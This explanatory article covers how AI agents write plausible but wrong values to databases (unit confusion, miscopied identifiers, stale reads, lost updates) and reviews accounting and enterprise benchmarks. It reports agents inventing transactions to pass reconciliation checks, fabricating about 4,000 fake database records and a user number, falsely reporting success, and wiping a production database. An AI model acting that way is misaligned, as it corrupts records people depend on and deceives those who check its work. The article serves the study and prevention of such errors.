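# Wrong values in database writes by AI agents: how they arise, how to detect them, and when to refuse the write

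## How an agent changes a database record

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that a programmer has made available to the model, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or changes a row in a database. Businesses now let agents change prices, balances, stock levels and job records, and some of the values agents write are wrong but look plausible. A *hallucinated value* is a plausible value that the agent writes without support from either its sources or a correct calculation.

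In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), CJ Combs, a consultant at the firm Columbus, describes a cleaning company whose employees upload a form after each job. An agent determines whether the form should update an existing record or become a new one. A wrong choice can overwrite a "good" record and create an inaccurate timeline, which could affect payouts. Combs was describing a risk, not an actual loss, but the example fairly represents the damage at issue, which is small, local, and expensive mainly if nobody notices it.

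Deleting a whole database is a separate problem, and far more visible than writing a wrong value. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, in April 2026. Customers lost reservations and could not find records for people arriving to collect cars. A wrong price, by contrast, can go unnoticed for months in an otherwise correct table.

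### One item and two changes

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table is a *record* and each column is a *field*. The *schema* is the definition of the table: the names of the fields, the type of value each one holds, and the rules those values must satisfy. Take a shop whose table of items contains this record:

| item_id | unit_price_cents | stock | version |
|---|---|---|---|
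| A-204 | 1250 | 40 | 17 |

The price is in euro cents, so the item costs €12.50. The version number goes up by one whenever the record changes, so software can check whether the record has changed since someone read it.

An agent is told to raise an item's price by 8% and deduct the 5 units that the shop has sold. The new price is 1250 × 1.08 = 1350 and the new stock is 40 − 5 = 35. If the agent writes those two numbers and nobody else is working on the item, the record is correct.

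Suppose instead that the agent writes a price of 13.50. That is the right amount in euros, but the field holds cents, so the shop now offers the item for 13.5 cents. If the agent writes 13500, the price is ten times too high, at €135. The stock can be wrong even when the model makes no mistake. Suppose another worker sells 10 units just after the agent reads the record. The true stock is then 30, and the agent should write 25. Instead, it subtracts 5 from the 40 it read and writes 35, which is 10 units too many.

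### From the read to the tool call

An agent first reads the record it will change by calling a tool, such as `get_item`. Ordinary software then queries the database and returns the record as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model "never runs anything on its own". Under this contract, the model emits a structured request, the developer's code carries out the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of another request, or stops for some other reason.

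The returned text is added to the model's *context*, the input from which it generates its next words, including the instruction, the earlier tool calls and their results. The context now holds a copy of the record. The state in that copy (price 1250, stock 40, version 17) is the *baseline*, the state that the agent read and on which its new values depend. The copy does not update when the record changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists some ordinary ways the copy and the record come to differ: another process changes the record while the agent is planning, or the agent reads from a replica, a secondary copy of the database that lags behind the main one. In the replica case, the baseline is out of date from the start.

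The copy can also be shortened or deleted during a session. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes a function that shortens any tool result longer than 500 characters once it is more than two turns old, and that Anthropic advises developers of long-running agents to clear out old tool results. Developers have good reason to do this, since contexts fill up, but in a long session the line with the price may be gone by the time the model needs it.

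Next the model generates a value. Unless the developer has supplied a calculator, the model gets from 1250 × 1.08 to 1350 by generating the digits piece by piece, as it generates words, rather than by multiplying as a spreadsheet would. It may write out some working first.

The model then emits a *tool call*, a structured request with named arguments that ordinary software executes. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it consists of an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input object that conforms to the tool's own schema. Leaving out the identifier, the call in the example looks like this:

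```json
{
  "name": "update_item",
  "input": { "item_id": "A-204", "unit_price_cents": 1350, "stock": 35 }
}
```

The tool's schema lists the arguments and their types. It is separate from the database's schema, though the two are often similar. Software can check every call against the tool's schema, and can even restrict the model to output of the right form during generation. But in a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Getting the Parameters Right* that only 2.1% of the failed calls violated the schema. The rest were well formed but contained wrong values. The preprint is mainly about the interfaces of cloud networks, where arguments are deeply nested, so the percentage may be different for a shop. A well-formed call can still contain a wrong value there, because 13.50, 13500 and 1350 all satisfy a schema that asks for a number.

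### From the tool call to the commit

With the call, the model's part in the write is over. A piece of software, usually called a handler, takes the arguments and turns them into a statement in SQL, the language in which programs query and change relational databases. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents against replicas of services such as Slack and Box, has handlers of this kind: each one validates the request against the specification of the interface, performs the corresponding operation on a PostgreSQL database, and returns a response in the documented format. For the item in the example, the handler would send something like this:

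```sql
UPDATE items
SET unit_price_cents = 1350, stock = 35, version = version + 1
WHERE item_id = 'A-204';
```

The database receives two finished numbers. The statement does not include the 8%, the 5 units, or any other record of the instruction and arithmetic behind those numbers.

The database now checks the record's new contents against its *constraints*, the rules in the schema that stored values must satisfy. If a value violates a constraint, the database raises an error. Otherwise, the change goes through as part of a *transaction*. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* describes a transaction as several steps bundled into a single operation that happens completely or not at all. In its example, Alice pays Bob $100, and the bank wants neither the debit nor the credit to take effect without the other. *Committing* a transaction makes its changes permanent and visible to all other users of the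 database, while rolling it back cancels them.

A programmer can open a transaction, run several statements, look at the result, and only then commit. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* explains that without an explicit transaction, the database treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds. If an agent's handler sends a bare `UPDATE`, the database therefore commits the new price once the constraints pass, with no pause for a further check unless someone builds one in.

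When a statement violates a constraint, neither field changes. A bad stock figure therefore also blocks a good price in the same statement, and the record stays at 1250 and 40. This is a simple case of *failing closed*, which means making no change when a check fails or cannot be completed. For example, a check cannot be completed if the handler asks a separate service to approve each new price and the service does not reply. A handler that fails closed then leaves the price at 1250, while one that fails open writes whatever the agent proposed. Failing closed can also block a correct change, such as a proposed price of 1350 that was right.

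Finally, the handler returns a result, which enters the context, and the agent reports to the user. The report is weak evidence of what happened, because the absence of an error shows only that the statement ran. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of agents in business software, describes an agent asked to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent identified the right mail account and called the right update tool, but it stored the value as text, and the software treats any non-empty text as "true", so the reply stayed on. The agent still reported success and quoted the stored value and the time of the update as proof. This is a single case that the preprint presents as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. It does explain why some benchmarks don't rely mainly on the agent's account of its work. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which has 507 cases from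 business workflows, mainly tests agents by comparing the final database with the expected contents, field by field. Only 30 of the cases also test the agent's closing message.

### Why the database accepts a wrong value

The type of a field is the weakest rule in a schema. According to PostgreSQL's *Numeric Types*, an integer field accepts any whole number from −2147483648 to +2147483647. It can therefore store 13500 but not 13.50 without changing it. Many price fields use a decimal type, which accepts both.

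PostgreSQL's *Constraints* describes types as "too coarse" for many applications. In its example of a remedy, a product's price is a decimal number with a check that it must be greater than zero. Suppose the shop has copied that check and added another that stock must not be negative. Prices of 13.50 and 13500 would both pass, as would a stock of 35.

The shop could write somewhat stricter rules. PostgreSQL's manual also has a check across two fields, which requires the regular price to be higher than the discounted one. If the item had a discounted price of 1100 cents, that rule would stop 13.50 but not 13500. A ceiling of 10000 cents would stop 13500, but it would also prevent the shop from selling anything for more than €100. A more useful rule would prevent a price from rising more than tenfold overnight, but an ordinary check constraint can't enforce it. PostgreSQL supports such checks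 only on the new or updated row, so they can't access the 1250 that the 13500 replaces. The comparison has to happen elsewhere, for instance in the handler.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the limit of database constraints in *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* by calling the database an "arbiter of consistency" and not an "arbiter of fact". Their preprint is still very optimistic about constraints overall, and a small experiment explains why. They asked a commercial model, Qwen-Plus, to schedule three jobs on three machines, twenty times. All twenty schedules were well formed, but each put two operations on the same machine at the same time, and the constraints rejected them all. They conclude that the model need not be reliable because the storage layer enforces correctness.

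That seems right for double-booked machines, though one model on one small problem is a weak test. A double booking is a contradiction between stored rows, which a database can detect. The wrong price of 13500 doesn't contradict any stored row, because no row in the shop's database records that somebody asked for 8%. Lin and colleagues accept that an invented fact will get through if it conflicts with nothing already stored, and that catching it takes an outside source, a cross-check or a person.

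### Where a written value comes from

If the error is not visible in the stored number, the next step is to check where the number came from. A value in a tool call can come from four sources.

The agent may *copy* a value from a source. The identifier A-204, for example, comes from the instruction or the data the agent read, and anyone who has the source can compare the two. The agent may also *calculate* a value, such as 1350. There is no text to compare this value with, but software that has the inputs and the rule can repeat the calculation.

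The model may *supply a value without a source*. Tools often have required fields, and a model may fill one for which it has no information. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, the model may fill in New York. The document adds that Opus models are much more likely than Sonnet models to ask for the missing value, but that neither behaviour is guaranteed. Models can also supply quantities this way. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor who received 72 eggs because his agent had put four cartons of 18 in the basket. Eggs were not on the shopping list, and the agent could find no note explaining the quantity.

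The value may instead be *carried over from an old read*, as with the stock of 35. The agent subtracted correctly, but from an outdated stock of 40. Repeating the subtraction would give 35 again, so only rereading the database can reveal the error.

Researchers who label the origins of arguments use slightly different categories. Ma and colleagues use text matching to sort values by whether they appear in the visible part of the dialogue, appear only in earlier history, match after a change of format, match a default in the tool's schema, or match nothing. *SAP* (2026), a preprint on generating training data for tool use, tags each argument as coming from the initial state, an earlier tool output, an earlier user message, the model itself, or a fallback. Both schemes suit their purposes, but they would blur two distinctions that matter for database writes: whether a value was calculated or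 invented, and whether it is current or out of date. Under text matching, a correctly calculated 1350 and an invented price both match nothing, while a stock of 40 from an expired read matches the visible text exactly.

A value's origin also doesn't establish whether it is right. In one of the benchmarks that Ma and colleagues use, 77% of the values that match a schema default are correct, against 75% of those in plain view. Another benchmark consists of financial queries, and its wrong calls were made by taking correct calls and altering one argument in each by rule. There, only 45% of the values that match nothing are correct, against 97.5% of those in plain view. Some of that gap may reflect the rule, so these figures don't show how often live agents are right when they supply values that match nothing.

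## How plausible but wrong values arise

People entered wrong values into databases long before agents did, and database researchers have named most of the resulting errors. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 types of error in relational databases. It distinguishes invalid values, such as a salary of −54000, from values that are valid but incorrect, such as a salary of 10000 for somebody who earns 54000. A constraint can reject the negative salary but not the incorrect positive one.

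The catalogue isn't about agents, but a wrong price is the same error whoever entered it. The causes differ. A clerk may enter 13500 instead of 1350 by hitting the wrong key, while a model can produce the same error without typing. A model can also do things few clerks would, such as making up a colleague's user number.

### Magnitude slips and unit confusion

A *magnitude slip* is a number wrong by a power of ten. If v* is the correct value and v is the stored one, then v = v* × 10ⁿ, where n is a nonzero integer. If an agent should raise an item's price to 1350 cents, writing 13500 is a slip with n = 1, and writing 135 is a slip with n = −1.

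A model can produce a plausible but wrong number by adding or dropping a zero, or by misreading a decimal separator. In a German price list, "1.250" usually means 1,250. An agent that reads it the American way, as 1.25, makes the price a thousand times too small. Bhadauria and colleagues mention mistyped separators as a source of numbers that are syntactically valid but incorrect. They add that downstream systems often flag these as formatting problems because nobody can identify the cause from the number.

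*Unit confusion* is a number that is right in one unit and sits in a field that holds another, like the 13.50 euros in the shop's field for cents. Bhadauria and colleagues say that an incorrect unit error occurs when

Unit(a) ≠ M(Unit(a))

Here *a* is an attribute, or column of the table. Unit(a) is the unit associated with that column, and M maps something in the database to what it should represent in the real world. In their example, a salary column should be in euros, but some employees' salaries are in dollars.

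Strictly speaking, this formula compares units for a whole column, because it has no term for the row. The explanation that Bhadauria and colleagues give is wider and covers single records in a different unit, which is the more likely result of an agent's mistake. For one write, a more exact condition would be

unit(t.a.v) ≠ Unit(a)

where t.a.v is their notation for the value v in column a of row t, and unit(t.a.v) is the unit in which the agent expressed that value. The trouble is that the database has no record of this unit. It holds 13.5, and not "13.5 euros", so anyone who wants to know what the agent meant must guess from the size of the number or return to the source.

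The size of the error depends on the conversion factor. A price entered in euros in a field that holds cents is wrong by a factor of 100. If a doctor orders 50 micrograms (0.05 milligrams) of a drug and the agent writes 50 in a field that holds milligrams, it records a thousand times the dose. Because these factors are powers of ten, the stored number looks just like a magnitude slip. The cause still matters when repairing the data, because an agent that dropped a zero may have done so once, whereas an agent that takes the price field to be in euros will probably make the same error in every item it writes.

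Errors from other conversion factors are harder to notice. A weight in pounds entered in a field for kilograms is about 2.2 times too high. Dollars entered in a field for euros are even harder to notice because the two currencies are close in value, so a salary of 52,600 looks reasonable in either.

### Miscopied numbers and identifiers

An agent can make mistakes even when copying values that are already in its context. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that when accountants ask a model to turn several pages of bank statements into a table, rows go missing, digits change places, and minus signs disappear. The article gives no error rates, and some of these errors may come from the software that turns a scanned page into text before the model receives it. It says that better scanning software and a strict schema reduce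 the errors, but not enough to let the model work unaided.

A missing minus sign throws a total off by twice the amount. If a shop refunds a customer 1250 cents and the agent records +1250 instead of −1250, the day's total is 2500 cents too high. Two swapped digits turn 1350 into 1530, which would look like an ordinary price.

Swapped digits in an identifier are worse, because the write misses the intended record. Suppose the agent writes A-240 instead of A-204. If the shop has no item A-240, the `UPDATE` matches no row, and PostgreSQL reports zero rows changed without raising an error. If A-240 exists, it receives the price and stock meant for A-204, which keeps its old ones. Both records are then wrong, even though the price and stock in the call were correct.

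Bhadauria and colleagues describe a related category, the *incorrect reference*, which is a foreign key that points to an existing record, but the wrong one. A foreign key is a field that holds the identifier of a record in another table. In their example, the record of an employee in department 30 gives department 10. A database can check that department 10 exists, but not that the employee works there.

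An agent may also have to find an identifier that the instruction doesn't contain. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, tested this in EntCollabBench, a simulated company where 11 agents in six departments handle technical incidents, personnel cases and customer complaints. In one run, an agent had to assign a personnel task to an employee, Helen Zhou. It made up a user number for her, and the assignment in the database didn't change. In another run, an agent assigned the case to the wrong person, which is more harmful because the wrong assignment took effect.

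An agent can also copy a value correctly from a document it shouldn't have relied on. *FinBalance* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn bundles of business documents into accounting entries, contains an invoice that charges a customer 0% sales tax based on an exemption certificate. The certificate has expired, and a notice in the same bundle gives the California rate of 8.25%. If an agent recorded 0%, the entry would match the invoice, but the books would understate the tax on a $1,000 sale by $82.50.

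### Wrong calculations, and right calculations from the wrong figures

Language models have improved at arithmetic but still make mistakes without help. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) gave five systems, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 everyday calculation tasks from finance, health, physics and other fields. The systems got between 45% and 63% right. Rounding accounted for 35% of the errors and calculation mistakes for 33%. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska have ties to Omni Calculator, which makes online calculators and has an interest in the result. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

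An agent that has no rounding rule can write a price that is off by a cent. An 8% increase on an item at 1285 cents gives 1387.8, but the field holds whole cents. The shop may want 1388, or it may always round down to 1387. The agent will pick one, and it may pick differently next time. A cent hardly matters on one item, but on an invoice with many lines, rounding can make the total differ from the sum of the lines.

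Developers can remove most of this problem by giving an agent a calculator or letting it write and run code. A harder problem is that the model can still calculate correctly from the wrong figures. Suppose the shop's item also has a discounted price of 1100 cents. An agent takes 8% of 1100, which is 88, adds it to the regular price of 1250, and writes 1338. Both steps of the arithmetic are correct, but the agent should not have used 1100, and a calculator can't detect that mistake.

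The best current evidence suggests that strong models fail mainly in this way. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accountants wrote 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, such as reconciling accounts and posting bills. The researchers then sorted 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models according to the main cause of failure. Reasoning failures were the largest group for every model, making up 59% of the sample for Muse Spark 1.1, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79% for Claude Fable 5. None of the 74 was a failure to use a tool properly. The models often found the right documents and computed correct intermediate values, but then applied the wrong basis, source or authorisation.

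Some of the cases are instructive:

- Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission, and released $15,000 that the charity was not yet free to spend.
- GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of hotel room-nights, but first subtracted the rooms that were out of order.
- On a task about a new tenant, both of these models gave the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole company.

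Each of these mistakes produces a plausible number. The floor area was even a correct figure from a real lease, but it was not the one the field required.

Benchek and colleagues used a language model to label the failures in a small sample of 74 attempts. They chose attempts with low scores, so the percentages describe how failures divide among categories, not how often failures happen.

In a worked example from the same paper, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as recoverable costs, which belong in a different account. The agent, running on Muse Spark 1.1, was supposed to find the error. It compared the firm's ledger of recoverable costs with the matching account, found zero in both, and concluded that no adjustment was necessary. But the $23,500 was missing from both, and the agent had not opened the document that authorised the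 firm to recover the fees. Agreement between two records is good evidence only if the same mistake couldn't have affected both.

### The wrong field and the wrong category

A *misfielded value* is a correct value in the wrong field. In the notation of Bhadauria and colleagues, a value is misfielded when t.a₂.v ≠ M(t.a₂) and t.a₂.v = M(t.a₁). This means column a₂ holds a wrong value that belongs in column a₁ of the same row.

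The shop's tool takes a price and a stock level. If the agent swaps a price of 1350 cents with a stock level of 35, the database records a price of 35 cents and a stock level of 1350. Both values are positive whole numbers, so they pass the constraints. Bhadauria and colleagues say that such errors are hardest to detect between similar fields, which are common in business records: order and delivery dates, billing and shipping addresses, net and gross prices. Yu, Wang and colleagues saw agents confuse an account's internal key with its email address. Software can easily catch that error because only the email address contains an @ sign.

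Many fields hold a category from a fixed list, such as the status of a task. Yu, Wang and colleagues found that agents in EntCollabBench often called the right tool and gave an argument the wrong business meaning. Among these errors, a wrong category value was the most common. Some of their examples show how little separates such a call from a correct one:

| What the task required | What the database contained afterwards | What the agent did |
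|---|---|---|
| An incident in the category "software" | Category "inquiry-help" | Left out the category |
| A help article linked to a case as "applied" | An article linked as "suggested" | Named the argument `link_type` instead of `used_as` |
| A personnel task with the status "ready" | Status "draft" | Chose the wrong status |
| A personnel task of the type "checklist" | No type | Left out the type |

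In the first two rows of the table, the wrong value came from the receiving software, which filled in a default where the model had left a gap. The incident had the right caller, urgency and assignee, so it looked complete, but it would not have appeared in the list of software incidents. For the link to the help article, the difference between "suggested" and "applied" matters because an applied article solved the customer's problem, while a suggested one only might have.

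These defaults complicate the finding by Yu, Sun and colleagues, described earlier, that few failed calls violate the tool's schema. If a tool ignores unknown arguments and makes most others optional, its schema is very hard to violate, so some mistakes that could have raised an error produce wrong values instead.

In one large test on real business data, Digits, an accounting software company, had 19 models categorize 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. According to Public Accountant, no general-purpose model put more than 70% of the transactions in the right category. Digits reported that its own product did better, so it had an interest in the result. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

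Still, Digits offers a convincing explanation for many of the errors. A payment to Uber might be a travel expense if it comes from one account and a direct cost of serving customers if it comes from another, even though the transaction text is identical. A model given only that text will guess the usual category, which is wrong for any business that categorizes those payments differently.

### Values invented to fill a gap

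Software often refuses a form with an empty required field, and people were filling such fields with something long before AI agents existed. Bhadauria and colleagues call the result a *disguised missing value*, a value that lies in the permitted range and looks valid although the true entry is "missing". Their example is an employee who had not yet supplied a tax number when the company hired him. Somebody entered 12 345 678 901, which satisfied the rule against empty fields but hid the fact that the number was missing.

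Placeholders entered by people tend to be easy to spot because people use the same ones repeatedly, such as 999, −1 or "Unknown". Bhadauria and colleagues warn that detection becomes very difficult, or even impossible, when a placeholder occurs only once or a few times and fits the other values in the column. Language models are well suited to producing such values. Asked for a tax number, a model can generate a new, realistic one for each employee.

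Earlier examples of this behaviour included the city that a model may fill in for a weather query. Helen Zhou's user number is another. The agent needed her number to complete a tool call but didn't have it. It should have looked her up, asked, or stopped.

An agent can also invent whole records. In AccountingBench (2025), a test by the research group Penrose Labs, models kept the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data. Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month, but drifted by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, in later months.

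The models nevertheless kept passing the test's reconciliation checks, which are meant to expose errors by comparing the books with another record of the same money, such as a bank balance. Models could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up", according to Penrose's page, as quoted in a Hacker News discussion of the benchmark preserved on the site frontpage. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this.

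According to Penrose, the models added entries to make accounts balance. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of entries they added or how much of the 15% these explain. Other mistakes also contributed. Public Accountant mentions wrong categories, and transactions that models recorded before they understood the source data and then struggled to correct. Penrose used mid-2025 models and the books of one company.

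Even with these limits, the result matters for anyone who designs checks, because an agent that must make two totals agree, and can add entries to one of them, can always succeed. A reconciliation is good evidence when the person doing the books has no wish to cheat and couldn't easily get away with it. Human bookkeepers can also be tempted to force a match, and they call a figure added only to make the accounts balance a plug entry.

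In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, said publicly that Replit's agent, which writes and runs software, had filled a database with about 4,000 people who didn't exist, although he had told it not to make up data. This is one customer's account of one project, and it doesn't establish why the agent did it. But it fits the pattern in AccountingBench, where an explicit instruction also didn't stop the agent from inventing data.

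### Causes inside the model

Most explanations for these errors are conjecture. The causes people usually suggest are the way models represent numbers, the difficulty of copying from a long context, and the pressure to complete a form.

Software cuts text into *tokens*, the pieces that a language model takes in and generates. Many systems split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits. If a price is stored in cents, a system that starts from the left splits 1350 (€13.50) into 135 and 0, and 13500 (€135) into 135 and 00. The correct price and the tenfold price therefore begin with the same token, and only the next token distinguishes them. Other systems give each digit its own token, so the tenfold price has one more zero token at the end.

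This suggests how a magnitude slip could happen, but it doesn't show that tokenization causes the slips that end up in databases. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same price changes with the digits grouped in different ways and counting how often the result is wrong by a power of ten. Neither Benchek and colleagues nor Yu, Wang and colleagues ran such a test. Both groups classified failures by reading what the agents did.

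There is slightly more evidence about long contexts. A model that copies a price has to pick it out from everything else in its context, so if the context contains forty prices, thirty-nine of them are wrong. That, too, is only a plausible explanation. But in 7 of the 74 failures that Benchek and colleagues examined, the model worked out a correct intermediate figure and later dropped or contradicted it. They also compared three models with and without a limit of 5 million tokens per task, and all three scored slightly higher with the limit. They suggest that a model without a limit keeps exploring after it has found its best answer, and that the accumulated text may then dilute the final submission. This explanation is a guess, though a sensible one.

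A higher number of errors in long runs doesn't prove that length causes them, because length partly reflects difficulty, and hard tasks also produce more mistakes. Benchek and colleagues found that, under a given spending limit, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, but scores went up when the researchers raised the limit. In AccountingBench, the books got worse as the year went on, but the later months also inherited the errors of the earlier ones, so nobody can tell from the totals how much of the drift came from long contexts.

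When a developer restricts a model's output to a tool schema that requires a number and doesn't allow "unknown", the model can avoid writing a number only by not making the call. It is uncertain why models so often make the call anyway. Penrose's researchers thought that their instructions were "lost in the interest of making forward progress", which reasonably describes the behaviour but doesn't measure its cause. Perhaps training rewards models for finished tasks more than for honest refusals. APEX-Accounting can't settle this. Its designers excluded every task that required a person's involvement, so it couldn't show whether a model would ask a question instead of assuming an answer.

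Benchek and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on causes by varying the software around the model. They ran eight models in a simple loop and again in a more elaborate system resembling the one used by Ramp, the finance company that helped build the benchmark. The elaborate system checked the arguments of each tool call before running it, blocked repeated calls and carried out writes one at a time. Average scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points. Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, the only change that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

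The elaborate system changed several things at once, so the experiment provides little evidence about any single check. But its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that strong models fail mainly because they garble their tool calls. They fit much better with the failures that Benchek and colleagues describe, in which the call is well formed but the value in it comes from a bad decision.

### How often agents write wrong values

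The available figures on agent errors are discouraging, but they measure several different things, and none is quite the error rate that someone considering an agent for their own records would want to know.

Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each of the 160 tasks in APEX-Accounting. Each task had about 14 criteria on average, such as stating a particular total correctly. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria overall and 58.6% on the 26 tasks that involved entering or updating transactions, bills and invoices. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and on 93 tasks no model produced a completely right answer even once.

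This doesn't mean that two in five of Claude Fable 5's entries were wrong, because a model can also fail a criterion by leaving something out or not explaining a discrepancy. The graders looked at the agent's final message, not the records in the accounting software, so an agent could post a correct entry and lose marks for describing it badly. Benchek and colleagues also selected the tasks because three leading models had done poorly on them, so an office's ordinary work presumably contains more easy cases.

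Performance also depends on the spending limit. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50. A business that runs the agent on a tight budget may therefore get much worse results than the headline score.

For EntCollabBench, Yu, Wang and colleagues recorded the databases' contents before and after each of the 200 tasks in which agents had to change business records. Three language models judged the results by majority vote, using the database changes as evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 59% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 44% and GPT-5.4 33.5%.

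Besides supplying wrong arguments, agents forgot to pass work to a colleague, passed it on without the necessary details, or created a new record after failing to find the old one. Yu, Wang and colleagues say that many failures occurred after the agent had chosen the right kind of tool, but they give no count for each type of error. The five types they describe as especially common include neither magnitude slips nor unit confusion, perhaps because the work in their simulated company involves names, categories and statuses much more than sums of money. A benchmark of price changes could produce a very different mix of errors.

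Errors also add up over a sequence of tasks. In multi-stage work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78% of the stages but only half of the full sequences. The lower figure is more relevant to a business that cares about the final state of its records.

On the FinBalance benchmark, models often produced believable entries but did badly on the final balance sheets, according to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*. The balance sheets they reported also differed significantly from the ones their own entries added up to, even though the models had all the numbers. This is another reason not to accept an agent's summary as evidence of what it wrote.

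Scores published by vendors need particular care. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 models on 101 tasks for its *AI Accounting Benchmark* (2026), from classifying transactions to closing the month's books. In another edition, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026), no model scored above 85%, and the best missed about one task in six. DualEntry has an interest in showing that models need accounting software around them, and a missed task, like a missed criterion, is not the same as a wrong value in a database.

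Some evidence from real offices is more encouraging. Public Accountant reports on a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI-enabled bookkeeping software closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner on average, with no drop in the quality of the books. But accountants remained in charge of the work in those firms, so the study is much better evidence about people who use AI to help with the books than about an agent that writes to them alone.

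None of these works gives the share of an agent's writes in a running business that are wrong. The benchmarks score whole tasks, criteria, or final balances. Digits used real transactions, but it tested how well models could sort them afterwards rather than what agents had written to live books.

Even a very high accuracy rate might not be good enough. An agent that makes 2,000 writes a day and gets 99.9% of them right still leaves about two wrong values in the database every day, or about 730 a year. The rate alone doesn't show whether those errors are misplaced cents or doses a thousand times too large. To measure its own agent's accuracy, a business has to take a random sample of writes and check each one against the documents, instructions and calculations that should have produced it.

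## How records change between the agent's read and its write

In the shop example, the agent subtracted correctly but from an outdated stock value, which gave the wrong stock of 35. Its baseline was *stale*, meaning it no longer matched the database when the write took effect.

### The lost update

In that example, the agent had to deduct 5 units while another worker sold 10. The other worker may be a person, an ordinary program or a second agent.

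| Time | Agent | Other worker | Stock in the database | Units really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reads 40 | | 40 | 35 |
| 5 s | Works out the new values | Sells 10, reads 40, writes 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 20 s | Writes 35 | | 35 | 25 |

The stock figure no longer reflects the ten sales. Database engineers call this a *lost update*, in which a later write, computed from an older read, overwrites a change. The database raises no error because both statements, run fifteen seconds apart, were valid and set the stock to an acceptable number. The record's version went from 17 to 19, but an `UPDATE` that doesn't compare the current version with the one the agent read still succeeds.

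Neither worker did anything wrong. If the agent had written first and the other worker last, both starting from 40, the recorded stock would be 30 and the agent's deduction of 5 units would have been lost instead. Later correct updates don't remove the error. If the next worker sells 3 units and writes 32, the figure is still ten too high, and it stays that way until somebody counts the shelf or the shop sells units it doesn't have.

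One worker can erase the other's change even when they are changing different things. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that open the same file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug in a different function, and whoever saves last erases the other's work. A database tool can cause the same problem if it always writes the whole record. Suppose the agent only has to raise the price, but `update_item` also requires a stock level. The agent sends the new price, 1350, and the stock level it read earlier, 40. If a sale has lowered the stock since that read, the write sets it back to 40.

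*S-Bus* (2026), which presents software for coordinating agents, formally defines the problem. Two agents read the same version of some shared data, both commit expecting it to still be at that version, and the second doesn't reread it after the first has committed. An earlier draft defined the problem by its result, as a final state "outside every valid goal trajectory", but reviewers objected that nobody had agreed on what counted as valid. The new definition is much easier to test, but it also covers harmless cases, such as two agents correcting the same misspelt name in the same way.

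### How long the gap lasts

Ordinary programs also lose updates, but they usually leave little time between reading a record and writing to it. Yang and colleagues point out that a tool call takes milliseconds, while a model may reason for seconds or minutes before making one. During that time, other users and programs can change the records the agent has read.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured this gap for GPT-4o in a simulated version of Slack, the messaging software. In pairs of calls where the second relied on the first, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between them. Fusing each pair into a single tool that ran both steps without going back to the model cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Almost all of the delay therefore came from the model. GPT-4o is an old model that answers without long reasoning, so a current agent that reasons at length before each write probably leaves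 a longer gap.

An agent may read a record and then act on it after someone else has changed it. Security researchers call this problem *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU, because a program checks a condition and then acts when the condition may have changed. An attacker can exploit the gap, but a colleague who records a sale during it can have the same effect. Lilienthal and Hong looked for this gap in the 66 ordinary tasks of their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, which cover banking, travel, messaging and office work. They marked a task as vulnerable if one tool call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. By this test, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable.

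They tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, and 14% in the sequences the agent produced.
- Fusing tools shortened the gap.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three runs, and the 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans. The benchmark also counts opportunities for a stale baseline, not wrong writes. Its most useful finding for a business is probably that most multi-step tasks depend on something staying the same.

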